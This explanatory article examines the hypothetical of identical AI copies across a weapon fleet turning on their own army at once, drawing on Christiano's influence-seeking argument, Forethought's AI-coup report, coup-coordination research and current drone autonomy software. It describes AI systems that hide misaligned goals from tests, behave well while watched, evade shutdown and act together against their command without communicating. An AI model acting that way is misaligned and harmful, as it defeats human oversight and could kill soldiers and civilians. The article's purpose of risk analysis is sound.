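# Simultaneous misaligned action by identical AI copies across a weapon fleet

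## The claim that a weapon fleet running one AI model could turn all at once

Simultaneous defection is a hypothetical failure of military AI in which many weapons running copies of one model act against their legitimate command at about the same time, without communicating with each other. Suppose an army has 1,000 armed drones that all run the same model and have obeyed their operators for a year. Training has also given the model an aim that neither its developers nor the army intended, and obedience has so far served that aim well enough. Then circumstances change, and attacking the army's own bases would serve it better. Whatever leads one drone to conclude this is also present in the other 999, so all of them may attack within the same hour. A thousand soldiers could hardly do this without first recruiting one another, and human plots tend to fail during recruitment.

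Whether a weapon fleet could turn all at once depends on separate claims about software, training, coordination and military force, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

### Models, copies and fleets

A *model* is a trained AI system, defined by its *weights*, the numbers set during training. Two computers that hold the same weights hold the same model. A *copy* is one running instance of the model. It has the same weights as every other copy but its own memory and its own inputs, such as what its camera picks up and which orders reach it. Unlike two soldiers from the same training course, who remain different people, two copies differ only in their circumstances and in any randomness the software adds when it picks an output.

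A weapon fleet can run an AI model in two places. *Autonomy software* is the program aboard a vehicle that navigates, finds targets and cooperates with other vehicles. According to *Drone Swarms Go to War*, the Ukrainian army already deploys small armed swarms with software from Swarmer, a US-based startup, and the drones coordinate which attacks first and when. Software can do that without having any goal of its own. An *orchestrator* sits between a human operator and many vehicles and turns one command, such as "watch this road", into tasks for each. For the whole fleet to turn, a thousand copies aboard drones would have to reach compatible decisions, whereas a single copy could be enough if it is the orchestrator that assigns every drone's tasks.

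A *misaligned goal* is a goal that a model acquired in training and that its developers and owners did not intend. "Goal" here means a steady tendency, across many situations, to pick actions that bring about a particular outcome. It does not imply feelings or consciousness.

### How training can produce a goal nobody chose

A modern model's aims come from training, not from code that developers write line by line. Training repeatedly scores the model's behaviour and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Because the adjustments depend only on the score, any aim that leads to high-scoring behaviour can survive, including one that the developers would reject if they could read it.

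Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) argues that a model with an unwanted aim might score well in training. Suppose the candidate systems have come to understand their situation fairly well, and one of them happens to seek influence for itself. It would score well, because performing well is a good way to gain influence. A drone model that aimed to stay in service and control more equipment would fly its practice missions as carefully as a model that aimed only to fly them properly, so their scores would not distinguish them.

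Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce an influence-seeking system instead of one with the intended goal, and he gives reasons on each side. Influence is useful for a great many goals, while the intended goal is a narrow target, which suggests that influence-seekers are common among the possible outcomes. On the other hand, training changes a successful system gradually, so a system may learn to do roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. But its grasp of the intended goal may still be imperfect at that point, and then a little more influence-seeking would raise its score as readily as a little more understanding. He concludes that influence-seeking very plausibly arises by default. He bases this on reasoning about how selection works, and his essay reports no experiment.

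Unintended goals can also come from a bad measure. Developers train on what they can count, and one of Christiano's examples is using a drop in reported crimes as a proxy for a drop in actual crimes. A drone model scored on confirmed hits would learn to produce them whether or not they helped win the battle.

### Six conditions

For the 1,000 drones to turn together, six things have to be true.

1. The weapons share a model. Each vehicle carries a copy, or an orchestrator that runs the model directs them.
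2. The model holds a misaligned goal, and in some circumstances that goal favours acting against the army. A harmless quirk would not be enough.
3. The copies pick the same moment and compatible actions. Drones that defected on a thousand different days would amount to a string of accidents, and the army could ground the fleet after the first few.
4. Each copy is willing to act. One that expects to act alone faces destruction or retraining for nothing, so its choice may hang on whether it expects the others to join.
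5. Tests have not exposed the goal. Developers usually layer several safeguards, but Dung and Mai (2025) point out that layers protect only so far as they do not all fail under the same conditions.
6. The force is large enough to matter, once the army has used its loyal units, its off-switches and the drones' limited ammunition against it.

The claim requires all six conditions, so its probability is the product of six factors, each the chance that one condition holds given that the earlier ones do. If every factor were 0.5, the product would be 0.5⁶, or about 1.6 per cent. This figure only illustrates the arithmetic, as nobody has measured the factors. The conditions should not be treated as independent, because a model that can recognise a good moment to act (condition 3) is probably also better at recognising a test (condition 5), so evidence for one is some evidence for the other.

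### Events that look the same from outside

Soldiers attacked by their own drones could not tell from the attack alone that a misaligned model was the cause, because a malfunction, a hijacking or an unlawful order could look much the same.

The same malfunction can occur in every unit without the AI having any goal. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a report for the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, Paul Scharre describes eight F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific. When they crossed the international date line, all their onboard computer systems shut down, and the air force nearly lost the aircraft. Testing had not caught how crossing the line would affect the software. In *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025), published in Small Wars Journal, the defence analyst Branko Ruzic describes a similar failure in trained models. A targeting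 model mistakes an ally's Soviet-era tank for an enemy's because its training data contained such tanks only on the enemy side, and every node that runs the model repeats the error.

Identical units change the risk because they can share a flaw. If each of 1,000 drones has an independent 1 per cent chance of failing on a given day, about ten will fail, and the chance that all of them fail is one in 10²⁰⁰⁰. If the 1 per cent is instead the chance that something triggers a flaw common to the whole fleet, the average is still ten failures a day, but all 1,000 drones fail together on about one day in 100 and none fail on the other days.

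A shared bug or a shared misaligned goal could affect the whole fleet at once, but the two differ when engineers investigate. A faulty drone makes its error whether or not anyone is watching, so engineers who recreate the conditions will see it again. A copy with a misaligned goal could have reason to behave well under observation and to evade a shutdown command. However, Christiano sees no clean line between a system whose measured goal has broken down and a system that was never pursuing that goal.

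In a takeover, a person chooses the goal and the timing. Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* explains that autonomy makes this easier. An attacker who finds a flaw in a crewed fighter's software might ground the aircraft but would struggle to control it with a pilot in the cockpit. With an autonomous vehicle, the attacker need only change the high-level instructions, and the vehicle will carry them out. The attacker could also be an insider. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, describes *secret loyalties*: someone at an AI company builds a model that covertly serves one person, the military robots that use it pass their security tests, and later they carry out a coup for that person. Such a plot resembles simultaneous defection in nearly every respect, including the shared model and the clean test record. But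 somebody chose the goal, so investigators can look for a conspirator and perhaps for tampered code or training data, neither of which would exist if the goal had arisen by accident.

A fleet can also turn on its own country by obeying its commander. Forethought calls this a flawed command structure and gives an example in which a military, under pressure from a rival, replaces soldiers with robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which takes priority. The head of state gives an illegal order and the robots carry it out. Bystanders might think the machines are revolting, even though they are following the chain of command. Forethought's remedy is to have autonomous weapons judge orders for themselves and sometimes refuse them, even when a military leader insists they are legal. This is hard to reconcile with the worry about defection, because a weapon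 that can refuse unlawful orders on its own judgement can also refuse lawful ones.

Inkstick's *Will AI Weapons of War Start Communicating With Each Other* raises a related fear, that weapons will communicate with each other and devise tactics nobody scripted. Simultaneous defection needs no communication between the drones, so jamming their radio links would not rule it out. ScienceAlert's *1000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* covers a *Science Advances* study in which AI agents choosing between two meaningless options could converge on one without a leader or any reward for agreeing. The researchers warn that agents which are each aligned can still settle into a misaligned state as a group. The fault then lies in the group, whereas condition 2 puts it in the weights of every copy. Testing one drone by itself might in principle uncover a bad goal in the weights,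 but it would reveal little about group behaviour. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* finds this gap in current evaluations of AI agents.

### From mass fratricide to AI-enabled coups

Discussion of the military side of the idea usually starts with Scharre's 2016 report, which uses the term *mass fratricide* for large numbers of weapons turning on friendly forces. Defense One had published the same phrase in April 2015. Scharre bases his argument on "damage potential", the harm a failing weapon can do before a human corrects it. He compares two weapons that home in on enemy radars. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a target its operator picked. The Harpy, a munition that circles and searches, stays up for more than two and a half hours and finds radars for itself. If both had the same fault and mistook friendly objects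 for enemy ones, the Harpy would have far more time and space in which to hit the wrong target. An autonomous drone with several missiles could do even more damage, because it could keep attacking until it ran out.

Scharre then argues that because a software flaw in one weapon is probably present in all weapons of the type, militaries have to consider the combined damage that all those in operation could do. People, by contrast, differ enough that thousands of them are very unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way, which Scharre counts as a kind of resilience. His main historical case is the American Patriot air defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft in a total of 11 engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Humans were involved in both shootings and failed to prevent them, but they regained control afterwards. Scharre argues that if nobody had been able to halt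 the Patriot, it could have killed many more people.

The causes Scharre lists are hacking, enemy manipulation, unexpected interactions with the environment, and malfunctions or software errors. None of the weapons he describes has an aim of its own. They are rigid, and keep following their programming where a person would notice that it no longer made sense. Scharre mentions artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could weigh the wider context and adapt to new situations, in only one footnote, where he says it might bring more serious problems and refers the reader to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The report is therefore good evidence that shared software can make weapons fail together, but it provides no evidence that they would rebel.

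Christiano's essay, published three years later, describes AI systems that seek influence but hardly mentions weapons. At first these systems are useful and seem harmless. Some occasionally fail badly, and people fix those. Eventually society depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover from what he calls a "correlated automation failure". At that point the systems have more to gain from what follows a catastrophe than from continuing to cooperate. He expects the failure to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when a few systems go wrong and the disturbance pushes others into conditions that their training did not cover. In a quieter variant, military leaders issue an order that nothing obeys, and their attempt to respond runs into the same problem.

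Christiano's systems, though, are the varied ones that run companies, police forces and ministries. They fail together because they face the same change in incentives and because one breakdown sets off the next, not because they share identical weights. Two comments under the essay come closer to the claim about weapon fleets. Carl Shulman, another writer on AI risk, objected that the phrasing led readers to imagine a future without robot armies seizing control, even though any effective army would be robotic by then. Wei Dai remarked that AI systems avoid the coordination costs humans face because they can become clones of one another, though he was thinking of companies and national economies. Christiano discussed force more bluntly in a later interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), saying that once people have delegated their work to 100 billion AI workers, that collective "could clearly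 stop you" from reversing the decision.

Forethought's April 2025 report also covers the military, but in its scenarios people rather than AI systems start the plots. Executives of AI companies, heads of state or officers use AI forces that they don't have to persuade. An entire AI workforce could be copied from a few compromised systems, and whoever controlled a widely used AI adviser could have every copy tell officers at the same moment to support a coup. Weapons designed in a hurry by one company's AI might also share so much software that a single hacker could break into most of them through a handful of vulnerabilities, which is one reason the report favours several suppliers.

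Misaligned goals are a side issue in Forethought's report. Forethought holds that the danger exists whether or not developers learn to align AI, and adds that plotters who had failed to align their systems might stage a coup without knowing that those systems were deceptively misaligned. The coup could succeed for a while, until the systems seized power themselves. This is close to simultaneous defection, with the humans' coup as a first stage. In its main argument, Forethought does not explain how the systems would choose when to act, or why each would expect the others to follow.

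## Why human forces need recruitment and conspiracy to turn

Human plotters also have to agree on when to act and give others a reason to follow them, which they can do only by talking to people who might report them. Military coups are the best-documented cases of armed forces turning on their own governments. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh examines why some coups succeed and others fail. He drew on 300 hours of conversation with participants in 10 coup attempts in Ghana and a statistical analysis of every coup attempt in the world from 1950 to 2000, according to his summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are military coups based on popular opinion?* (2016).

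### From the first approach to the broadcast

The plotters behind Turkey's coup of 27 May 1960 needed to recruit only a few people but had to worry about many more. *The Turkish Military in Politics, and the Attempted Coup of 15-16 July* (Hale, 2018) describes how a group of middle-ranking officers started the plot and recruited four generals only at a late stage. The chief of the general staff and the general enforcing martial law in Ankara stayed loyal to the prime minister, Adnan Menderes. The general enforcing martial law in Istanbul sympathised with the plotters but took no active part, and a general at the Third Army's base in Erzurum did not take a side until the last moment. In the early hours, the plotters seized the capital's strategic points, arrested the president and the chief of staff, and captured the radio station, where they announced their takeover at 4.36 a.m. They caught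 Menderes in western Anatolia later that day.

Most coups need the same steps. According to Defence-in-Depth's *How do Military Coups Fail?* (2016), the plotters first have to plan without alerting loyal colleagues or the security services. They then have to control transport and communications, and arrest or otherwise neutralise the country's leaders before those leaders can respond.

Plotters find it hard to choose when to act because waiting another week might bring in another regiment, but it also gives informers more time to expose the plot. Every unit taking part must know the date and hour in advance, so any of them could reveal the plan. *When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) models plotters as acting at the first moment when their prospects justify the risk of hanging.

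Most of the army will still be undecided when the coup begins, and the plotters have to persuade it that they are winning. On AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, a co-author of Forethought's coup report, describes one tactic from Singh's book. The plotters call the senior commanders to a meeting and tell them that everyone in the room has agreed to a coup. Perhaps some have, and others have given ambiguous answers. If nobody objects, each commander takes the others' silence for support. A radio broadcast serves the same purpose for the rest of the army. According to *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, Orbach's 2017 review of Singh's book, Singh thinks plotters waste airtime by explaining why their cause is just, and should instead announce that they have already won and that the important people have joined them. Even if the announcement is false at first,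 it may win them the support that makes it true.

### Coups as coordination games

Singh treats a coup as a *coordination game*, a situation where "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). Officers dread a fight within their own army and dread being on the losing side of one, so they try to guess which way their colleagues will go. Singh is arguing against two older views, that a coup is a battle won by the stronger side and that it is a violent election won by the more popular side.

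Singh formalises this with a standard two-player game called the battle of the sexes. As an example with invented numbers, suppose two colonels each command a brigade. Colonel A prefers the government and Colonel B prefers the plotters, but both would rather end up on the same side than fight each other. Each gets 2 points if both back his preferred side, 1 if both back the other side, and 0 if they split. Let q be the probability A assigns to B joining the coup. Joining is then worth q to A and staying loyal is worth 2(1 − q), so A joins if q is above two-thirds. B joins if he thinks the chance of A joining is above one-third. Their preferences change the threshold, but a colonel who dislikes the coup will still join if he is confident enough that the other will.

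The game has two stable outcomes, in which both colonels stay loyal or both join, and the plotters must move the army from the first to the second. A minority can win this way. On AXRP, Davidson imagines plotters with a tenth of the army who storm the main buildings, threaten the key commanders into silence and claim victory on the radio. Two-thirds of the army may privately back the old leader, but they don't know this about one another, and asking around is dangerous because the new regime might hear of it. They lack *common knowledge*, a fact that everybody knows and that everybody knows the others know. Singh made the related point in an interview for WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition* that Twitter spreads information very well, but privately.

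Reviewers have found weaknesses in the theory. Seven of the book's eight case studies come from Ghana, and Orbach wonders how well they describe coups elsewhere. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters seized a major television station and broadcast to the nation, as Singh would have recommended, but still lost. They had failed to kill President Erdoğan, who reached the public through an aide's phone, and angry crowds surrounded their tanks. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* discusses a 1967 coup attempt in Ghana that Singh says nearly succeeded through control of information. By his own account, it failed when loyal mid-level officers confronted and arrested the plotters, which suggests that loyalty mattered more than messaging. These objections weaken the argument for the power of broadcasts, but they don't refute the claim that officers watch one another before choosing a side.

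### Who succeeds, by rank

Of the 471 coup attempts in Singh's data, 238, just over half, succeeded. Hale reports that coups led by generals succeeded almost 70 per cent of the time, compared with just over 40 per cent for those led by majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels, and under 30 per cent for those led by junior officers and enlisted soldiers.

Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, found a wider gap with newer data on 477 attempts between 1950 and 2017. They sorted plotters by whether they belonged to the political elite, which rank indicates only roughly. Officers inside the elite succeeded in 76.4 per cent of their attempts, compared with 29 per cent for officers outside it.

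These figures fit poorly with the idea of a coup as a battle, because majors and colonels command the fighting units. Generals directly control fewer soldiers but have more influence over what everyone else believes. They can also use the ordinary chain of command, in which case the officers below them need only follow orders as usual.

The success rates are a poor measure of how hard it is to organise a coup. Anderson (2016), in *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*, quotes Singh's definition of an attempt, which requires explicit action by some part of the security forces and excludes mere conspiracies. A plot that an informer exposed before anyone acted is therefore not counted among the 471 attempts. Capozza adds that plotters choose when to launch, so a success rate near one-half reflects how much risk they will accept, and a general picked at random would not have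 a 70 per cent chance of taking over his country.

### The arithmetic of secrecy

A simple formula shows why recruitment is dangerous. Suppose each person the plotters approach informs on them with probability r, independently of the others. A plot that makes n approaches then stays secret with probability

(1 − r)ⁿ.

If each approach has a 2 per cent chance (r) of exposing the plot, the chance that it stays secret is about one-half after 34 approaches, about 13 per cent after 100, and about 0.004 per cent, or one in 24,000, after 500. The 2 per cent is an illustrative assumption, and the results depend heavily on it. At 0.1 per cent, the plot would have about a 61 per cent chance of staying secret after 500 approaches.

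The result also depends on the assumption of independence. If the army hates the government so much in half of all plots that nobody informs, and each person in the other half informs with probability 4 per cent, the average is still 2 per cent. Yet about 51 per cent of plots would survive 100 approaches, compared with 13 per cent under the simple formula. Plotters also choose whom they approach, starting with friends and old classmates from the military academy, for whom r is presumably low. The risk grows as they move on to people they know less well.

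n is the number of approaches, not the number of soldiers. Ten battalion commanders can bring several thousand troops with them, and at r = 2 per cent a plot survives ten approaches 82 per cent of the time. Secrecy is therefore much harder for a thousand privates who want to rebel against their officers than for a few generals who want to use a thousand privates. The contrast between soldiers and drones is strongest in the case of the privates. Copies that exchange no messages make no approaches, so n is zero and they can't be discovered this way, although tests might still expose their shared goal.

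*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) is the best-known attempt to estimate how long a conspiracy can last before one of its members exposes it. The physicist David Robert Grimes modelled this and concluded that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more quickly become untenable. According to Schneier on Security's *The Mathematics of Conspiracy*, the model predicts that a faked Moon landing would have been exposed in 3.7 years, a suppressed cure for cancer in 3.2 years, and a conspiracy to hide harm from vaccines in 3.2 to 34.8 years. Grimes also ran the model against two real cases of secrecy, the American surveillance programme PRISM and the Tuskegee syphilis experiment.

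Critics have attacked both the mathematics and how others used it. Skepchick's *No, Scientists Didn't Disprove Conspiracy Theories with Math* agrees with another writer that a basic error at the start of the model throws off everything after it, but accepts that more people and more time make exposure more likely. The philosophical article *Do conspiracies tend to fail?* calls the study "seriously flawed in multiple ways" and raises the more general problem that nobody knows how many conspiracies succeed, because successful ones may never come to light.

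Even a corrected version of Grimes's model would be a poor guide to coups, because it describes conspirators who must stay silent for years or decades about something that has already happened. Coup plotters need secrecy only until they act. If a secret as big as a faked Moon landing really would take more than three years to leak, a two-month plot would face little risk from leaks of that kind. The main danger is that an officer who is asked to join will refuse and report the plot to his superiors, which is the risk that r represents. Singh's data cannot be used to estimate r because they exclude plots that ended this way.

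### Refusal, rival units and the fear of acting alone

Even plotters who keep their plan secret eventually need people to obey their orders. Soldiers differ in what they are willing to do. Some will refuse outright, and others will slow-walk an order, complying late or badly without openly defying anyone. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* counts both kinds of resistance among the checks on governments. Its example is South Korea's 2024 constitutional crisis, in which various military commanders probably prevented something worse by refusing orders. The check works against both plotters and heads of state, since either may need soldiers to do something illegal.

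It is uncertain how much of this is conscience. Most of the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana told him that their political beliefs had little to do with the side they took, and that they backed the likely winner out of self-interest and responsibility for their soldiers. Davidson, discussing the United States on AXRP, instead describes military personnel as strongly opposed to breaking the law and as expecting the same of their colleagues. The two accounts can fit together, because in a coordination game an officer with no scruples may still refuse an illegal order if he believes that his colleagues have them.

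Rulers who fear their armies add further obstacles to a coup. Hale, drawing on work by the political scientist Jonathan Powell, describes how regimes in Syria and Iraq gave the military money and privileges, built up paramilitary forces beside the regular army, and divided the military into parts that distrusted one another. Syria had eight coups between 1949 and 1970, then none under the Assad family's regime before the civil war began in 2011. Rival units make a coup harder because a plotter has to approach people who have reason to report him, and even if he wins over his own division, another stands ready to fight it. But *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) notes that officers may retaliate against a ruler who is breaking up their army.

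Plotters also fear being the only ones to move. On 22 February 1962, the Turkish colonel Talat Aydemir had the support of crucial units in Ankara and at one point seemed ready to take the presidential complex. But the chief of the general staff and most of the armed forces opposed him, and he backed down to avoid a civil war. He tried again in May 1963 with less support and lost quickly, and Turkey executed him the following year. In some countries, plotters' families are punished too, according to *Coups and Regimes*, a researcher's overview of coup data.

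The Soviet coup of August 1991 collapsed because its leaders expected their troops to disobey. According to The Strategy Bridge, all the high-level officers supported the coup. In Singh's account, which Orbach summarises, the junta had far more force than the supporters of Boris Yeltsin, who led the resistance. Yeltsin's side spread the story that the plotters were decrepit old generals whose officers and soldiers were deserting them in great numbers. Much of this was misinformation, but the junta came to doubt its own army. Its members were almost certain that the troops would not obey, so they called off the attack on the parliament at the last moment, and the coup fell apart soon afterwards. Because the attack never took place, nobody can know whether the troops would have refused.

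### What makes soldiers act alike

Armies put a great deal of effort into making soldiers behave alike, so soldiers' decisions are not independent of one another. An army that acts together can also act against its own country.

Orders from commanders are the most direct cause of a human force turning. In Turkey in September 1980, the chief of the general staff led a coup that no part of the armed forces contested. The plotters did not need to recruit the lower ranks, who received orders through the usual channels and carried them out. In Egypt in July 2013, the military overthrew President Mohamed Morsi. The aftermath included what Human Rights Watch judged the worst mass killing in modern Egyptian history, according to Brookings' *In Turkey, putsched out*. Refusal by soldiers is a real check, but at times far too few have refused.

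A shared grievance can make officers easier to recruit before any plotter approaches them. Albrecht and colleagues argue that officers outside the political elite resemble ordinary citizens more closely than their superiors do and are more likely to share citizens' complaints. A price rise or a lost war can therefore anger hundreds of officers who have never discussed it, and r will be lower than usual when plotters approach them.

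Shared beliefs can also keep an army loyal to a murderous government. Orbach, who wrote a history of the German resistance to Hitler, says the plotters of July 1944 and their opponents agreed that soldiers steeped in Nazi ideology would not follow their generals against Hitler while he lived. After Joseph Goebbels announced on the radio that Hitler had survived the bomb, even people who had supported the plot began to desert it. Orbach cites this case against Singh's view that ideology does not matter. But ideology can matter without contradicting the coordination theory, because a belief that everyone is known to hold helps each soldier predict what the others will do.

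Scharre argues that thousands of people are very unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way. This holds for errors that arise separately in each person, but much less well when soldiers share an order or a creed. Even then, people, unlike identical AI copies, can usually still be divided after they have begun to act together, because their officers, rivals and government can all reach them with new information.

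The Japanese uprising of February 1936 is perhaps the closest historical parallel to the thousand drones. A group of junior officers, mostly lieutenants and captains, led more than a thousand soldiers into central Tokyo, assassinated political and military leaders and occupied a large part of the district. On the first day the army's senior leadership was split, and some undecided officers were starting to think the rebels would win. Then the emperor, whose authority even the rebels regarded as divine, ordered the army to suppress the uprising and said he would lead the Imperial Guard against it himself if the generals did not act. Over the third and fourth days the army turned against the rebel officers, whose soldiers deserted them.

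## What software today's weapon fleets share

The weapons in a fleet can turn on their own side together only if they share software, and in late 2026 most fleets share less of it than the thousand drones in the example. The American military buys autonomy software from several companies at once and has not settled on any of them. The programs that run on many vehicles are mostly too narrow to have a goal that could lead them to attack their own side. General-purpose language models might be able to have such a goal, and militaries have begun to place them between commanders and vehicles, where a single copy can affect a whole fleet.

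### The layers of an autonomous weapon

Besides autonomy software and an orchestrator, an armed fleet can have two other kinds of software. *Target recognition* labels what is in a camera image, such as a truck or a person, and the autonomy software acts on those labels. A *large language model*, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can translate a commander's words into instructions for the orchestrator or work out the plan itself. Each kind of software can come from a different company. *Autonomous Warfare*, from the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, lists target recognition and computer vision separately from the vehicles.

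Some of these layers may contain no trained model. ARI, an advocacy group that wants Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions, contrasts older weapons such as the Patriot with modern ones. The Patriot follows if-then rules that engineers wrote, so they can trace why an input produced a given output. A trained system learns its rules from data, and its designers cannot reliably predict what it will do in conditions unlike those it trained on. Christiano's argument about unwanted aims applies only to the trained parts.

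Trained software can have a misaligned goal only if it chooses between actions based on what they would lead to. For that goal to favour defection, the software would also need to represent the army it serves and have some idea of what disobedience would achieve. The software layers differ in how far they meet these conditions.

### Target recognition and the Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine, hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Kramer (2026) investigated the strike for The New York Times in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. Ukrainian officers and drone experts told him that operators had programmed the drone to fly to that station. Once it was close, it chose its exact target, most likely the propane tanks, without human involvement.

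Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that the drones carried cameras but had no antennas, and that none of the group of about six was transmitting radio signals. Investigators found that the drones contained the Jetson Orin, an Nvidia minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars. The one in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia was unencrypted, so investigators could view the terrain images the drone used to stay on course and code showing which kinds of object its developers had trained it to attack.

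Most of this account comes from one side in the war. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were Jetson Orins, but those photographs show two other drones. Meduza points out that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed three people. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, said it would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Even if every detail is right, people chose the petrol station and the software made only the final choice, which a remote pilot still made in earlier AI-equipped drones.

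Ukrainian drones may have killed Russian soldiers with no human oversight near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports that the drones were said to have been switched to a "Terminator mode", but treats the claim as unconfirmed. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes Kokhanovskyy, a figure in the Ukrainian defence industry, who said that operators had no connection to the drones and that "everything it sees will be killed". The account describes a single test mission. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has separately said that Ukraine is testing AI that selects its own targets in Crimea.

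The six drones over Zaporizhzhia come close to meeting condition 1 on a small scale. They probably ran the same recognition software, in which case they would all have targeted the same kind of object and shared any error in recognising it. But recognition software gives the same label to the same image whatever happens afterwards, so it cannot prefer one outcome to another and therefore cannot have a goal.

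Weapons that contain the same part may still run different models. United24 Media's *Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones With Nvidia AI and Western Tech* reports that Ukrainian intelligence found a Jetson computer in an upgraded Geran-2, Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed. Analysts also link the Jetson Orin to another Russian strike drone, the V2U, according to United24 Media's *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia's New AI-Powered Shahed-136 Drone*. The Jetson is a general-purpose computer, so two drones that carry it may have little software in common.

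Models trained separately can still share faults if they learn from the same data. Ukraine has given more than 100 companies access to battlefield footage so that they can train AI to hunt enemy drones, according to an announcement reproduced by Tom's Hardware. If some aircraft are under-represented or mislabeled in that footage, many companies' models could make the same errors, though this would not give them a shared goal.

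### One program on jets, boats and kamikaze drones

Of the software that weapon fleets share, individual autonomy products now run on the most kinds of vehicle. The clearest American example is Shield AI's Hivemind. In May 2026 the Pentagon chose it for LUCAS, a one-way attack drone that is based on the Shahed and costs about $35,000. Shield AI (2026) says that Hivemind lets groups of drones coordinate and change their plans in flight while humans keep control of strike decisions. The company also says Hivemind has flown on an uncrewed fighter built by Anduril, a Navy test aircraft, an Airbus helicopter and the Hornet, a drone made by the European company Destinus.

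In a test in Oklahoma, Shield AI's V-BAT, a drone that can circle for hours, flew high and acted as a radio relay for fast Hornet attack drones, according to RBC-Ukraine's *ШІ вперше керував бойовими дронами у системі рою*. The team loaded only a general mission plan before launch. When jamming cut the direct signal from the ground to the Hornets, the V-BAT passed on new tasks, and the company's Hivemind software recalculated routes and reassigned targets between drones without human intervention. In August, Hivemind steered a group of drone boats in Taiwan that identified and escorted a vessel, TechRadar's *Shield AI's Hivemind steers autonomous drone boat fleet* reports.

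The LUCAS project is at an early stage. A Pentagon official quoted in Defense Daily's *Shield AI's AI Pilot Software Selected To Provide Collaborative Autonomy To LUCAS* called it an "initial step to integrate and assess" Hivemind. Shield AI planned a demonstration for the autumn in which one operator would command a swarm, but neither the company nor the Pentagon appears to have published a result by mid-November. The nearest recent result involves other aircraft. Stassis (2026) reports in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* that Hivemind flew uncrewed fighters in a multi-ship formation for the first time and carried out tactics against aircraft beyond visual range.

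American forces used LUCAS drones in combat before Shield AI was chosen to supply an AI pilot for them. CENTCOM's *U.S. Launches One-Way-Attack Drone Force in the Middle East* (2025) announced the first squadron in December 2025. 45eNord.ca's *Le clone de drone Kamikaze Shahed-136 de l'armée américaine obtient la capacité* (2026) reports that American forces fired large numbers of the drones at Iran in the opening salvoes of the war that began on 28 February 2026. The same article describes Shield AI as one of several firms chosen, so Hivemind may never run on every LUCAS.

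It is also unclear from Shield AI's announcement how far "Hivemind" on a boat and "Hivemind" on a jet are the same model. A product name can cover many sets of weights, along with ordinary code, and a helicopter and a boat need at least different steering. Two drones of the same type with the same software version probably hold identical weights, because manufacturers copy software from a master version.

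Software like Hivemind comes closer to holding a goal than a recogniser does, because it compares possible routes and picks the one that best serves the mission. But the operator sets the mission before or during each flight, and public descriptions don't suggest that Hivemind represents much beyond the terrain, the other aircraft and the task. Training might still give it a bad habit, such as taking risks with friendly aircraft to finish a mission sooner. Copies across the whole fleet could kill people because of such a habit without being disposed to rebel in any circumstances.

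Ukraine receives more autonomy software than any American unit is known to have. EA WorldView reported in July 2025 that the US-German company Auterion had agreed to send it 33,000 AI "strike kits" by the end of the year under a Pentagon contract. Shield AI's president, Brandon Tseng, said in 2026 that his company had shipped hundreds of AI pilots there in a few months. He also claimed that ten out of ten drones now hit their targets, up from one in ten, though he was describing a product his company sells. Because the Ukrainian army uses software from at least these two suppliers and Swarmer, no single program runs the whole Ukrainian fleet.

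China is harder to assess. Fox News reports that China has demonstrated swarms of hundreds of coordinated drones but doesn't describe their software. That many drones can fly together by following one central script, with no trained model aboard any of them.

### How many weapons, and whose software

On 4 November 2026 the Pentagon announced that it had delivered more than 25,000 drone and counter-drone systems that year to Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. According to MeriTalk, more than 24,000 of these were counter-drone systems, over 100 were uncrewed boats and submarines, and just over 1,300, or only about one in 20, were one-way attack drones. There is no public figure for how many of the 1,300 run the same autonomy software, or any autonomy software at all.

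In its 2027 budget request, the Pentagon asked Congress for about $54 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which had previously received about $226 million, and about $74 billion for drones and counter-drone systems altogether, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon's New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026). The group's money would also pay for ordinary procurement, training and maintenance across the services.

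Congress has so far offered a small fraction of this. The House Appropriations Committee approved $1 billion for the DAWG in June, according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* proposes $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, including an additional $3 billion for the DAWG. Neither bill is law, and the Senate committee's draft text is dated 15 November 2026.

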